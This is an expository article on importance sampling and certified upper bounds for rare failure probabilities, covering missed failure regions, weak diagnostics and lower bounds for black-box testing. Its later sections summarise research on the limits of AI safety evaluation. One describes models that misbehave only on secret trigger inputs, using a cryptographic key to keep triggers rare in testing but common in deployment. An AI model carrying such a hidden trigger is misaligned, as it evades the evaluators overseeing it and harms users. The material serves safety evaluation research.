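# Obtaining high-confidence upper bounds from importance-sampling failure estimates

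## What importance sampling estimates and what an upper bound must guarantee

Importance sampling is a Monte Carlo method that uses random samples to estimate averages dominated by rare outcomes. The analyst samples the rare outcomes more often than they occur and multiplies each result by a factor that corrects for this. Physicists used forerunners of the method as early as 1949. Engineers now use it to estimate how often failures occur in safety-critical systems such as aircraft collision-avoidance software, self-driving cars and power grids. These systems fail so rarely that ordinary testing may find no failures.

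An importance-sampling estimate can look precise and still be far too low, because it misses any kind of failure that the tests never produced. A developer or regulator often wants a stronger result, an upper bound that the failure probability almost certainly does not exceed. Whether importance-sampling data can provide such a bound depends on what else the tester knows about the system.

### Weighted failures

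A neural network that steers an aircraft away from other traffic can be tested in a simulator. At each time step, the network receives an observation and picks an action, and the aircraft moves to a new state. The randomness comes from disturbances such as gusts, sensor errors and the other aircraft's manoeuvres. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats such a system as a black box. Testers can run it, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for formal proofs about their weights.

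Let x be the full sequence of disturbances in one run. The nominal distribution, p, gives the probability of each x in normal use, and engineers construct it from expert knowledge or recorded data. Every bound computed from simulated runs is therefore a bound for the simulator under the assumed p. If real gusts are stronger than the assumed ones, the bound does not carry over to the real aircraft.

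The failure set F contains every x that ends in a failure, here a collision. The failure probability μ is the probability of F under p. To observe more failures, the tester draws the tests from another distribution, the proposal q, and corrects for the difference between p and q with the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If q makes some pattern of gusts a thousand times as likely as it is in normal use, a collision under that pattern counts as one thousandth of a collision. The estimate of μ is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs, n.

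This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals μ. With f(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run, the proof takes two lines:

E_q[w(X) f(X)] = ∫ f(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

= ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = μ

The proposal density q(x) cancels in the estimator's expectation, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever a failure has positive nominal probability. This condition is easy to meet but does not help much in practice, because a proposal can satisfy it while giving some region of failures a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and tests are then very unlikely to sample that region.

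For a system that acts over time, the weight is a product of one ratio per time step. Each ratio is the nominal density of that step's disturbance divided by its density under the proposal. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) derives this by writing out the probability of a whole run under p and under q. The starting state, sensors, controller and dynamics contribute the same factors to both, so these cancel. The tester therefore needs to know only the two disturbance densities and can compute the weight without knowing how the controller works internally.

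But a product of many ratios can be very small or very large even when each ratio is close to 1. One of their test systems, a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, runs for 200 steps. A ratio of 0.95 at every step gives a product of about 0.000035, and a ratio of 1.05 gives about 17,000.

### Variance and the choice of proposal

Many proposals give unbiased estimates, but they differ greatly in how far a single estimate typically falls from μ. The usual measure is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by μ. In plain Monte Carlo testing, q equals p, every weight is one, and the relative error is about 1/√(nμ). A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/μ runs, or a hundred billion runs if μ is one in a billion (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*, lecture slides).

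For a general proposal the variance of a single weighted result is E_q[w²f] − μ². The first term equals E_p[wf], which is μ times the average weight of the failures that occur in normal use. Call that average weight w̄. Dividing by μ² gives

(relative error)² = (w̄/μ − 1)/n

A good proposal therefore gives failures small weights. Suppose an input X follows the standard normal distribution and the system fails whenever X is at least 4. Then μ is about 3.2 in 100,000, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. A proposal that shifts the distribution's centre to 4 makes half of the tests fail and needs about 450 runs for the same relative error. However, w̄ is an average over all failures, and a tester can estimate it only from the failures observed. If the tests miss a region of failures, the reported error can be tiny while the true error is very large.

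Finding a good proposal can take some insight into the system. Owen simulates a software project of ten tasks with random durations, which takes 18 days on average, and estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. His first proposal quadruples the mean duration of every task. Out of 10,000 runs, a single run carries 43% of the total weight, and the sample is equivalent to about five equally weighted runs. His next proposal lengthens only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the finish. With 200,000 runs, it gives a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1% of that, and cuts the variance by a factor of roughly 1,200 compared with plain Monte Carlo.

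In theory, an even better choice is the distribution q₀ that equals p(x)/μ on the failure set and zero everywhere else. Every test drawn from q₀ fails and has a weight of exactly μ, so a single run gives the right answer with zero variance. But the formula for q₀ contains μ, the quantity being estimated. Markov chain methods can sample from a distribution without its normalising constant, so a tester can in principle collect failures in the right proportions without knowing μ. However, the weight of each failure is p(x)/q₀(x), which can't be computed without that constant, so the samples alone don't determine the total probability of failure.

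In practice, testers fit a simpler distribution to the failures they have. The most popular way to do this is Reuven Rubinstein's cross-entropy method, which starts from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with a movable centre. The tester draws a batch of tests, weights the failures by w, and picks the member of the family that makes the weighted failures most likely. For the normal family, this means moving the centre to the weighted mean of the failures. The tester then draws a new batch from the new distribution and repeats. If a batch contains no failures, the update is zero divided by zero, so the method temporarily lowers the threshold for failure until the nearest misses count, fits to those, and works back up to the real threshold. Because the distribution is fitted to failures already found, it can cover one failure region and miss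 another.

### Certified upper bounds and coverage

A certified upper bound is a number U, computed from n tests, with the property that

P(U ≥ μ) ≥ 1 − δ

for that particular n and under stated assumptions. The probability δ of a wrong bound is a choice, often 5% or 1%. The randomness lies in the tests, since μ is a fixed number. If a thousand teams repeated the whole experiment with fresh tests and δ = 1%, about ten of them at most should expect to end up with a U below μ. Coverage is the usual name for how often a bound or interval contains the true value in such repetitions.

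Some allowance for bad luck is unavoidable. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives the example of a die that shows the same face in a million rolls but may still be fair. The bound U = 1 is always valid, but it gives the tester no information. A useful bound must be both valid and small, and for rare failures its size should be judged relative to μ.

An unbiased point estimate does not provide this kind of guarantee. Suppose the failure probability μ is 1 in 10,000 and a tester makes 1,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. In about 90% of such experiments, no run fails and the estimate is zero, so a tester who relied on it would conclude that the system never fails. In the rest, the estimate is at least ten times too high. Averaged over all such experiments, the estimate equals μ.

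The textbook method for getting a 99% upper bound is to add 2.33 standard errors to the estimate, with the standard error computed from the same data. The multiplier 2.33 comes from the normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of an average of n independent results with finite variance approaches a normal distribution as n grows, so the bound's coverage approaches 99%. This guarantee is asymptotic, and the theorem alone does not establish how far the coverage is from 99% for any given n.

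The required n depends on the unknown μ. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, study this problem for plain Monte Carlo. For small μ, the Berry–Esseen theorem limits the error of the normal approximation at finite n to about 0.475/√(nμ), even if the tester knows the true variance. With 30 expected failures, that is nearly 0.09, more than the entire 5% that a 95% bound allows for errors. Reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 2,000 expected failures. Bai and Lam point out that inferring nμ is near 30 from 30 observed failures itself relies on a limit theorem or a similar argument, so the reasoning is circular.

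The Berry–Esseen limit is a worst case, and the actual shortfall is usually smaller but still substantial. Bai and Lam warn that the coverage of the normal interval can be far below the stated level. Suppose, for example, that μ is one in a million and there are enough runs to expect five failures. The 95% normal interval then contains μ only if between three and eleven failures occur, which happens in about 87% of experiments. Nearly all the misses are in the dangerous direction, because in about 12.5% of experiments two or fewer failures occur and the whole interval lies below μ. When no failures occur, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point zero.

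Verification software has this defect too. Statistical model checkers estimate the probability of an event in a formal model of a system by running random simulations of the model. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the default methods of eleven such tools. It calls a method sound if, for the given number of runs, its coverage is at least the stated level at every possible value of the probability. Several textbook intervals reach that level only on average over all values. This matters for rare failures because a tester has one system with one μ, and it lies close to zero, where these intervals tend to have poor coverage.

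Five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from a fixed number of runs used a sound method, compared with two of the ten that can determine the number of runs themselves. A common stopping rule computes a new interval after every run and ends the test once the interval is narrow enough. This breaks the guarantee even for an interval that is sound at a fixed n. A chance streak of low results pulls the estimate towards zero and also narrows the interval, so the test tends to stop when the estimate is too low.

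Budde and colleagues then measured coverage on 44 benchmark problems, estimating average rewards rather than probabilities, with 5,000 repetitions of each problem and a stated level of 95%. Coverage of the normal interval averaged 94.6% and fell to 90.8% on the worst problem. With the stop-when-narrow rule, it averaged 93.7% and fell to 72.3%. The shortfall was mild on most of these problems, but the tester does not know in advance whether it will be mild on theirs, which is a difficulty for a safety case.

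### The plain Monte Carlo benchmark

With plain Monte Carlo there is no need for a limit theorem. Each run either fails or does not, so the number of failures in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution exactly, whatever n is. The exact binomial bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest μ at which so few failures would still have a probability of at least δ. If no run fails, this means solving (1 − μ)ⁿ = δ, which gives

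U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

The bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence (the "rule of three" in medical statistics) and about 4.6/n at 99%. To certify a failure probability of at most one in a million at 99% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 4.6 million runs without a failure. The tester needs about 6.6 million runs if one fails and about 8.4 million if two fail. The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand, for the same reason that the stop-when-narrow rule is unsound.

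Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true failure probability of one in ten million, ten times lower than required, has only a 63% chance of completing 4.6 million runs without a failure.

The choice of inequality greatly affects how many runs are needed. Three of the five tools with a sound method for a fixed number of runs relied on the Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of any bounded variable. The Okamoto bound is valid but impractical for rare failures, because its margin does not shrink as failures become rarer. After n runs without a failure, it gives an upper bound of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), so certifying a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 trillion runs.

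The exact binomial bound assumes only that the runs are independent and come from the nominal distribution. It doesn't require knowing where the failures lie or how many separate regions they form. An importance-sampling bound is worth computing if, at 99% confidence and with the same number of runs, it is lower than 4.6/n.

The binomial argument does not apply to weighted results, because under a proposal q a safe run contributes zero and a failed run contributes w(x), which can be any positive number. The mean of these contributions is μ. Budde and colleagues meet the same problem with rewards. No statistical method can guarantee coverage for the mean of an unknown distribution without an upper limit, because an outcome too rare to show up in the sample may be large enough to dominate the mean. In their example, a path with a probability of about one in a thousand accounts for the mean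 reward. With 500 runs, the 95% normal interval covers the true mean only about 39% of the time, because the runs miss the rare path about 61% of the time. An interval for μ would fail in the same way if a failure were very unlikely under q and had an enormous importance weight.

If the weights have a proven upper limit, Hoeffding's inequality and empirical Bernstein bounds can again give finite-sample guarantees, the latter by also using the sample variance. Only upper bounds need this limit. Weighted failures are never negative, so an unseen outcome can only raise the mean, and Budde and colleagues prove that a lower bound on such a mean can be guaranteed without any upper limit on the values. A tester who knows nothing about the size of the weights can therefore certify a minimum failure rate from the data, but not a maximum.

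## A proposal that covers one of two failure regions

A missed failure region can occur with only one random input. Let X follow the standard normal distribution, and let the system fail if X is at least 4 or at most −3.6. The right-hand region has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the left-hand region has a probability of 1.59 × 10⁻⁴. The total failure probability μ is about 1.91 × 10⁻⁴, and 83% of failures under this distribution lie on the left.

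Suppose a tester knows only about the failures near 4 and draws the tests from N(4,1), the normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1. This proposal is efficient for a system that fails only on the right. In the two-sided example, about 5,000 of 10,000 tests fail, and the estimate settles near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about one-sixth of the true value μ. The relative error computed from the data is 2.1%, so the usual 95% interval runs from 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.30 × 10⁻⁵, but μ lies more than 230 standard errors above the estimate.

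Plain Monte Carlo would work better for this tester. With 10,000 runs it finds only about two failures on average, but in about 80% of experiments at least one is on the left. The exact binomial upper bound from the Monte Carlo data at 99% confidence is 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ if no run fails and higher otherwise, so it always exceeds μ here. The textbook 99% upper bound from the importance-sampling data is only 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, less than a fifth of μ.

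### Why nothing looks wrong

The edge of the left-hand region is 7.6 standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, so each test has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of landing there. For 10,000 tests together, the probability is about one in seven billion. The importance weight under this proposal is

w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

which is about 0.0003 at x = 4 and about 5 × 10⁹ at x = −3.6. If one of the 10,000 tests did land on the left, the estimate would jump to more than 500,000, an absurd value for a probability. The estimator is unbiased only because of these jumps. An average jump of about a million, multiplied by a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, gives the missing 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

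The variance has the same source. The second moment of a single weighted result, E_q[w²f], is the sum of a contribution from each region:

right: 5.5 × 10⁻⁹

left: 5.8 × 10⁶

With 10,000 tests, the true standard error of the estimate is therefore about 24, but the tester, whose data contain only right-hand failures, calculates 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. Running a hundred times as many tests would make the reported interval ten times narrower, still around the same wrong value. The first failure on the left takes about 68 trillion tests on average.

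The reported errors do not help the tester choose a better proposal either. The table compares N(4,1) with a proposal centred on the left-hand region and with a mixture that draws half its tests from each of these two proposals. Only the mixture gives the right answer, and it has the largest reported error.

| Proposal, 10,000 tests | Typical estimate | Reported relative error | Estimate divided by μ |
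|---|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1% | 0.17 |
| N(−3.6,1) | 1.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0% | 0.83 |
| Half from each | 1.91 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5% | 1.00 |

### The theorem on undetected underestimation

The example is one case of a theorem by Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Their system fails if a standard normal X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and their proposal is N(γ,1). The two-sided example has γ = 4 and k = 0.9. They let γ grow, so that failures become rarer, and prove two things:

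- The true ratio of the second moment to the squared mean grows exponentially in γ.
- If the number of tests grows only polynomially in γ, then with high probability the estimate is close to P(X ≥ γ), the probability of the right-hand region alone. The same ratio computed from the data stays below a limit that grows only in proportion to γ.

At γ = 4, the true ratio is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, but the ratio estimated from the data is about 5.5. The gap between the estimate and the true value widens quickly as failures become rarer. At γ = 10, with k still 0.9, the estimate is about 15,000 times too low, yet the relative error calculated from 10,000 tests is only 3.4%.

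If k is below 1, the proposal misses the more likely failure region, and the estimate can be far too low. If k is between 1 and 3, it misses the less likely region, and the estimate becomes nearly right as γ grows, although the true variance is still enormous.

Arief and colleagues explain the theorem with dominating points. A dominating point is the most likely failure within its part of the failure set, and the two-sided example has one at 4 and another at −3.6. Under suitable conditions, a mixture of proposals with one component for each dominating point is efficient, as in the last row of the table, but a mixture that leaves one out may not be. In a black-box system the tester has no list of dominating points, so Arief and colleagues propose first learning an outer set of the failures and then searching it for dominating points.

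This problem is older than black-box testing. Large deviations theory describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink and which route to such an event is the most likely. A natural way to apply it to importance sampling is to centre the proposal on that route. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases in which this method performs badly. In some, the variance shrinks more slowly than that of plain Monte Carlo. In others, it grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite. In all of these cases, the rare event can happen in more than one way. Glasserman and Wang repaired each estimator by giving explicit weight to the less likely routes that the method leaves out.

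Their analyst at least knows the most likely route, but a black-box tester may miss it, and the usual search methods can make that more likely. If the cross-entropy method first finds failures on the right, left-hand failures become even rarer in its next batch. Multilevel splitting, another popular black-box method, has a similar risk. It raises the failure threshold in stages and uses random moves to generate new samples at each stage. If those moves rarely cross between regions, all the samples can end up in one. Arief and colleagues know of no efficiency guarantee for either method as testers usually run it.

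### What the estimator converges to when the sample is too small

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, worked out what an estimator like this one measures before it has enough data. In their setup, a run has T independent random steps and fails if the average step falls in some set. The number of tests grows exponentially with T, as n = e^(rT).

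The two-sided example fits this setting if the run has 16 standard normal steps and fails when their average is at least 1 or at most −0.9. Four times the average is a standard normal variable, so these limits become 4 and −3.6. The proposal N(4,1) corresponds to shifting the mean of every step from 0 to 1. Under this proposal, the probability of an average near x shrinks roughly as e^(−T(x−1)²/2) as the number of steps T grows, so a sample of size e^(rT) is likely to include such an average only if (x−1)²/2 is less than r.

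With 10,000 tests, r is about 0.58, and the sample reaches averages between about −0.07 and 2.07. This range includes the failures just above 1 but none of those at −0.9 or below. Choi and Glynn prove that the estimator then converges, to leading exponential order, to the probability of the reachable failures alone. If no failures are within reach, the estimate is zero. As r increases, the limiting estimate never decreases, and it reaches the correct value once the most likely failures come within reach. In the example, this requires an r of about 1.8, roughly three times the current value. Because the number of tests grows exponentially with r, that would take trillions of tests.

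The required sample size can also be written in terms of relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The zero-variance distribution q₀ is also the distribution of failures in normal use. Its relative entropy from the proposal q is

D = E[log(q₀(X)/q(X))] = E[log(w(X)/μ)]

where X is a failure drawn from q₀. Choi and Glynn find that the estimator needs roughly e^D tests. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a closely related result for general distributions, with explicit error bounds on both sides of the threshold. Choi's version dates from a 2014 dissertation, and the two lines of work were independent.

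The result of Chatterjee and Diaconis determines the sample size only if log(w/μ) is close to its average D for most failures. In the two-sided example, log(w/μ) is about −0.3 for a typical failure on the right and about 32 for one on the left, and neither is close to the average of 26.6. That average corresponds to about 350 billion tests, but that many would have only a 0.5% chance of including a failure on the left.

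In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) consider a sequence of problems, such as ever rarer failures. They show that the estimate divided by μ converges to one if and only if w(X)/(nμ) converges to zero in distribution, where X is a failure drawn from q₀. Roughly, n must be large compared with w/μ for nearly all failures, weighted by how often they occur in normal use. On the left-hand side of the example, w/μ is at least 28 trillion, so the condition points to a sample size in the tens of trillions or more, in line with the average wait of 68 trillion tests.

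Beh and colleagues also prove that observing many failures is not enough for the estimate to converge. The expected number of failures in the sample must grow without limit, but the estimate can fail to converge even when that happens. The 5,000 failures in the two-sided example are therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

A single failure region is much easier to handle. For a region with a flat boundary, Beh and colleagues show that D approaches about 0.42 as failures become rarer, if the proposal is the best-fitting normal distribution. The necessary sample size then hardly depends on how rare the failures are. But in practice the tester has to estimate the region's direction, and D grows without limit if that estimate does not become accurate.

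### What the usual diagnostics can detect

A system that fails only at 4 and above would produce the same 10,000 results as the two-sided system, except in about one experiment in seven billion. The estimate of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ is accurate for that system. A diagnostic that uses only these results must therefore accept the estimate for both systems or reject it for both.

The sample variance can reveal a proposal that fits the known failures badly, like Owen's first one for the software project, but it cannot reveal a missed region. Choi and Glynn point out that it is therefore dangerous to stop testing when the sample relative variance is small, because it can be small for a while before the tests reach the points that contribute most of the true variance.

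Chatterjee and Diaconis give a more general argument against stopping once the estimated variance falls below a tolerance ε. They prove that, for functions of bounded size, there is a sample size depending only on ε at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds however badly the proposal fits, although a worse fit can make the sample size needed for an accurate estimate arbitrarily large. The theorem has limited practical relevance, since for ε = 0.1 its upper limit on the sample size that meets the stopping rule is about 2 × 10³⁰³, but it does show that a small estimated variance doesn't prove convergence.

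Even the true variance would be an unreliable guide. For a single flat-sided region, the best-fitting normal proposal Beh and colleagues study gives estimates with infinite variance once failures are rare enough, yet those estimates converge with few samples. They conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than this proposal once there are enough runs for both to work.

The **effective sample size** is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It indicates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. The result depends on which weights the tester includes. In the example, it is about 1,800 if only the failures count, which seems adequate, but typically around ten if all 10,000 tests count, which seems far too low. The value for all tests depends only on the proposal and the nominal distribution, so it would be just as low for the system that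 fails only on the right, where the estimate is good. It shows that N(4,1) represents ordinary inputs poorly, which matters only if there are failures among the inputs that N(4,1) rarely samples.

A related check is whether the average weight of all tests is close to one, as it should be. In the example, the average is typically little more than 0.5, because the tests rarely include inputs below zero. Again, this shows only that the proposal covers the nominal distribution as a whole poorly. A proposal that covered everything except the left-hand failures would lower the average by just 0.00016, too little to notice.

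**Largest weight.** Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights, averaging this share over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if the average is small, for instance below 0.01. In the two-sided example, the share among the failures is about 0.001, so the estimate passes easily. They give a similar counterexample in which the proposal is uniform over N points and the target distribution puts about half of its probability on one of them. Until the sample size is comparable to N, a sample will probably miss that point, and all the observed weights will then be equal. Still, they expect the diagnostic to work in many natural problems, and it clearly outperformed the estimated variance in one of their simulations.

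Repeating the whole experiment with new random numbers helps little here, because a thousand repetitions would give estimates that differ by about 2%, and the chance that any of them includes a failure on the left is about one in seven million. Repeating the search for a proposal from different starting points is more informative. If one search ends near 4 and another near −3.6, the two estimates differ by a factor of five, so the tester knows that at least one is wrong. If all the searches end near 4, the left-hand region may simply be hard to find.

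**Logarithmic relative accuracy.** Choi and Glynn propose this measure as an alternative to the relative variance. For n = e^(rT) tests, it is the limit, as T grows, of

−(1/T) · log|estimate/μ − 1|

so a value of δ means that the relative error shrinks roughly as e^(−δT). For a logarithmically efficient estimator, one whose relative variance grows more slowly than exponentially in T, the value is r/2 at every r. This corresponds to the familiar rule that the error falls with the square root of the number of tests.

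The measure is most useful for showing where extra tests stop helping. Suppose the left-hand region starts at −4.8 instead of −3.6 and contributes only about 2.4% of μ. The estimate from N(4,1) improves normally for about 8,000 tests, then stays about 2.4% too low until the sample reaches the left-hand region, which takes more than 10¹⁸ tests. Plain Monte Carlo becomes more accurate at about 50 million tests. An error of 2.4% is harmless for most safety purposes, even though the true variance is enormous. For reasons like this, Choi and Glynn argue that the best proposal depends on the budget and the accuracy the tester needs. With the left-hand region at −3.6, the logarithmic relative accuracy is zero until r reaches about 1.8, which is correct because the estimate is useless.

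However, the definition contains μ, and the formula Choi and Glynn derive for the accuracy requires a minimum over the whole failure set. An analyst who knows where the failures lie can use the formula to compare proposals before testing. The tester in the example, who knows only about the failures near 4, would leave out the left-hand region and calculate an accuracy of r/2.

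## A failure region hidden from every black-box test

The proposal N(4,1) misses the left-hand failures because the tester centred it on the right. A better proposal exists for that system, but no proposal is safe for every system. A tester who knows nothing about where failures lie needs as many tests as plain Monte Carlo to certify an upper bound, whatever the proposal.

Here, "black-box" means that the tester may run the system on any input and see whether the run fails, but can't inspect or change the system and has no other information about which inputs fail. The tester does know the nominal distribution and the proposal. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) uses much the same definition and lets the tester choose each test based on earlier results.

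### The cell argument

Suppose the tester wants a certified upper bound below some small number ε.

1. Split the input space into 1/ε cells, each with nominal probability ε. If ε is one in a million, there are a million cells.
2. The proposal's probabilities for these cells add up to one, so their average is ε. At least one cell therefore has a proposal probability of ε or less.
3. Let the failures fill exactly that cell, so that μ = ε. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
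4. If they all miss, the record is the same as for a system that never fails, and the tester has to report the same bound for both. If that bound is below ε, it is wrong for the system with the hidden cell.

A tester who reports a bound below ε whenever no test fails therefore needs (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. The zero-failure rule for plain Monte Carlo has the same condition, so the tester needs just as many tests, about ln(1/δ)/ε, or 4.6 million at 99% confidence and ε = 10⁻⁶. The importance weights don't help, because a safe test's weight depends only on the two known densities and gives no information about untested inputs.

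The half-and-half mixture of N(4,1) and N(−3.6,1) gave the right answer in the two-sided example, but it rarely samples inputs near the middle. Suppose the system also failed in an interval about 0.0004 wide around 0.2, perhaps because of a programming error. This interval has about the same nominal probability as the whole left-hand region, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, but its probability under the mixture is only 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. An experiment of 10,000 tests would miss it 99.9% of the time, and the estimate would then typically be little more than half the true value.

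Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a simpler version of the argument for language models that testers probe with harmful requests. If the harmful outputs all come from a set of prompts that is very rare in the tests and very common in use, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. Kaur's example assumes a badly matched test distribution, but the cell argument shows that in the worst case even a well-chosen one gains nothing over plain Monte Carlo.

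The first step of the argument requires the nominal distribution to be spread out. If a handful of inputs made up most of normal use, the tester could try them all.

### Choosing each test after seeing the last

An adaptive tester can react to results, for instance by searching near a run that almost failed. To cover this case, let the failures fill a cell picked at random. As long as every test is safe, the results give no clue about which cell it is. Each test can rule out only one cell, so n tests hit the failing cell with probability at most nε, however the tester chooses them. A tester who always reports a bound below ε after a clean record is therefore wrong with probability at least 1 − nε, and needs

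n ≥ (1 − δ)/ε

A more cautious rule would report a low bound after some clean records but not others. Let β be the probability that it reports a bound below ε for a system that never fails. The same reasoning gives β(1 − nε) ≤ δ. With 100,000 tests, an ε of one in a million and δ = 1%, β is at most 1.1%, so the rule would almost never report a bound that low, even for a perfect system.

The adaptive limit in this example is 990,000 tests, compared with 4.6 million for independent draws, because a tester who knows the cells can test each one only once. But real failures need not fill a cell of any particular grid. If we divide the space into a vastly larger number of tiny cells and the failures fill a randomly chosen fraction ε of them, every new test has a probability of about ε of failing, whatever the tester has tried before. The probability that n tests all miss is then close to (1 − ε)ⁿ,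 so the adaptive tester also needs 4.6 million tests.

Kaur calls it an open question whether adaptive testing can beat the 1/ε scaling for rare harms. It can't if the tester assumes nothing about where the harms lie. Adaptivity does help in some related problems. Novak (2023), in *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration*, describes a classical theorem that it gives deterministic integration methods no advantage for a broad family of function classes, and a more recent finding by Stefan Heinrich that it helps randomized methods a lot for some classes. Those gains depend on function values that provide information about the rest of the function, but in the cell argument a safe run provides no information about any other cell.

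The difficulty remains even if the system must be simple. Wu and colleagues consider a tester that must count the failing strings among all k-bit inputs to within an error of M. Their hard case is a program that fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random point. The program only has to check whether the input is at least a and at most b, so a circuit whose size is proportional to k can implement it. They prove that if the number of tests times 2M + 1 is at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs, no tester can succeed with probability two-thirds on every such circuit, even with adaptive and randomized tests. With 40-bit inputs, a failing interval that covers one millionth of the inputs contains about 1.1 million strings, and a tester with 250,000 tests can't reliably distinguish it from no failures at all.

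### After other failures have been found

A tester who has mapped the right-hand region of the two-sided example perfectly can't tell from those failures whether there is a hidden cell elsewhere. To rule out an extra region as large as the left-hand one at 99% confidence, the tester still needs about 29,000 independent tests outside the known region in the worst case. Half the tests from N(4,1) fall inside the known region and don't count toward the 29,000.

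*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure not seen before. It focuses on new kinds because a developer can often fix a known kind or plan for it. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every run and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. However, the method requires tests drawn from the nominal distribution, or from a proposal whose weights have a known limit.

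Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with 538 categories of failure. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. If no session had failed, 29 would have been enough for a 10% bound at 95% confidence. Each new kind of failure pushes the bound back up, so it takes longer to reach the target when new kinds keep appearing. They also prove that no valid stopping rule is guaranteed to stop soon after the true probability falls below the target. If the probability is only just below the target, the expected wait can be arbitrarily long.

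### Two lower bounds on the error of any estimate

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves related limits for AI models that behave unsafely only on a set of trigger inputs. Let a be the probability of a trigger in one test and b the probability of one in deployment. Let L be the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and all others, where loss runs from 0 to 1. If the model always fails on triggers and never otherwise, L is 1.

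The first theorem concerns a passive evaluator, who draws n independent tests from a fixed distribution. For any way of estimating the deployment risk, the expected absolute error is at least

(bL/4)(1 − a)ⁿ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. If na is at most 1/6, this is at least 5bL/24. The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method. A single test can distinguish the two models with probability at most a, so the distributions of n results overlap by at least (1 − a)ⁿ. Where they overlap, any estimate must be far from the truth for one of the models. The factor of one quarter is conservative, since an evaluator with no information could do no better than guess halfway between the two risks and be wrong by half the gap.

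In the two-sided example, the left-hand region corresponds to the trigger set, with a ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and b ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. After 10,000 tests from N(4,1), the expected error is at least 4 × 10⁻⁵ for at least one of two systems, the two-sided one or the one that fails only on the right. This error is larger than the probability of the right-hand region.

The second theorem allows an adaptive evaluator. Srivastava uses a random hash function to choose the triggers, so that each input is a trigger with probability a and the answers to earlier queries don't help to find one. The expected error for some model in the class is then at least

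(aL/4)(1 − na)

and at least 7aL/32 if na is at most 1/8. For a trigger probability of one in a million and L = 1, this means an error of at least 0.22 in a million after as many as 125,000 tests. The deployment probability b does not appear because this construction makes triggers equally common, on average, in testing and deployment.

Both theorems assume that the safe and unsafe models behave identically on every non-trigger input. The adaptive theorem also requires deployment to be spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can try, a condition Srivastava does not state. If every user sent the same input, one test of that input would reveal the risk exactly.

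Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers rare in testing but common in deployment, even against an adaptive evaluator. Users hold a secret key that turns every deployment input into a trigger, and an evaluator without the key can't feasibly construct one. This result requires that the evaluator cannot sample real deployment inputs, because an evaluator who could draw from the nominal distribution would hit a trigger on the first test.

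These limits apply to the average error of an estimate. They don't directly determine how many tests a certificate takes, because a certified upper bound can be much too high and still be valid. Srivastava leaves open whether limits that hold with high probability exist for adaptive evaluators. The random-cell argument gives one for certified upper bounds, and the theorem of Wu and colleagues gives one for counting failures.

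### Knowledge that rules out hidden cells

The cell argument is a worst case over all failure sets. It breaks down if the tester can exclude enough of them.

**Smoothness.** Suppose the simulator in the two-sided example also reports a safety margin, the distance from X to the nearest failure, and the tester knows that this margin changes by at most 1 when X changes by 1. A test at X = 0 gives a margin of 3.6, so every input between −3.6 and 3.6 is safe. A second test at 3.6 gives a margin of 0.4, so inputs between 3.6 and 4 are also safe. If the tester counts all other inputs as failures, the upper bound is 1.91 × 10⁻⁴, which is exactly μ. This bound takes two tests and is certain to hold if the assumption about the margin is right.

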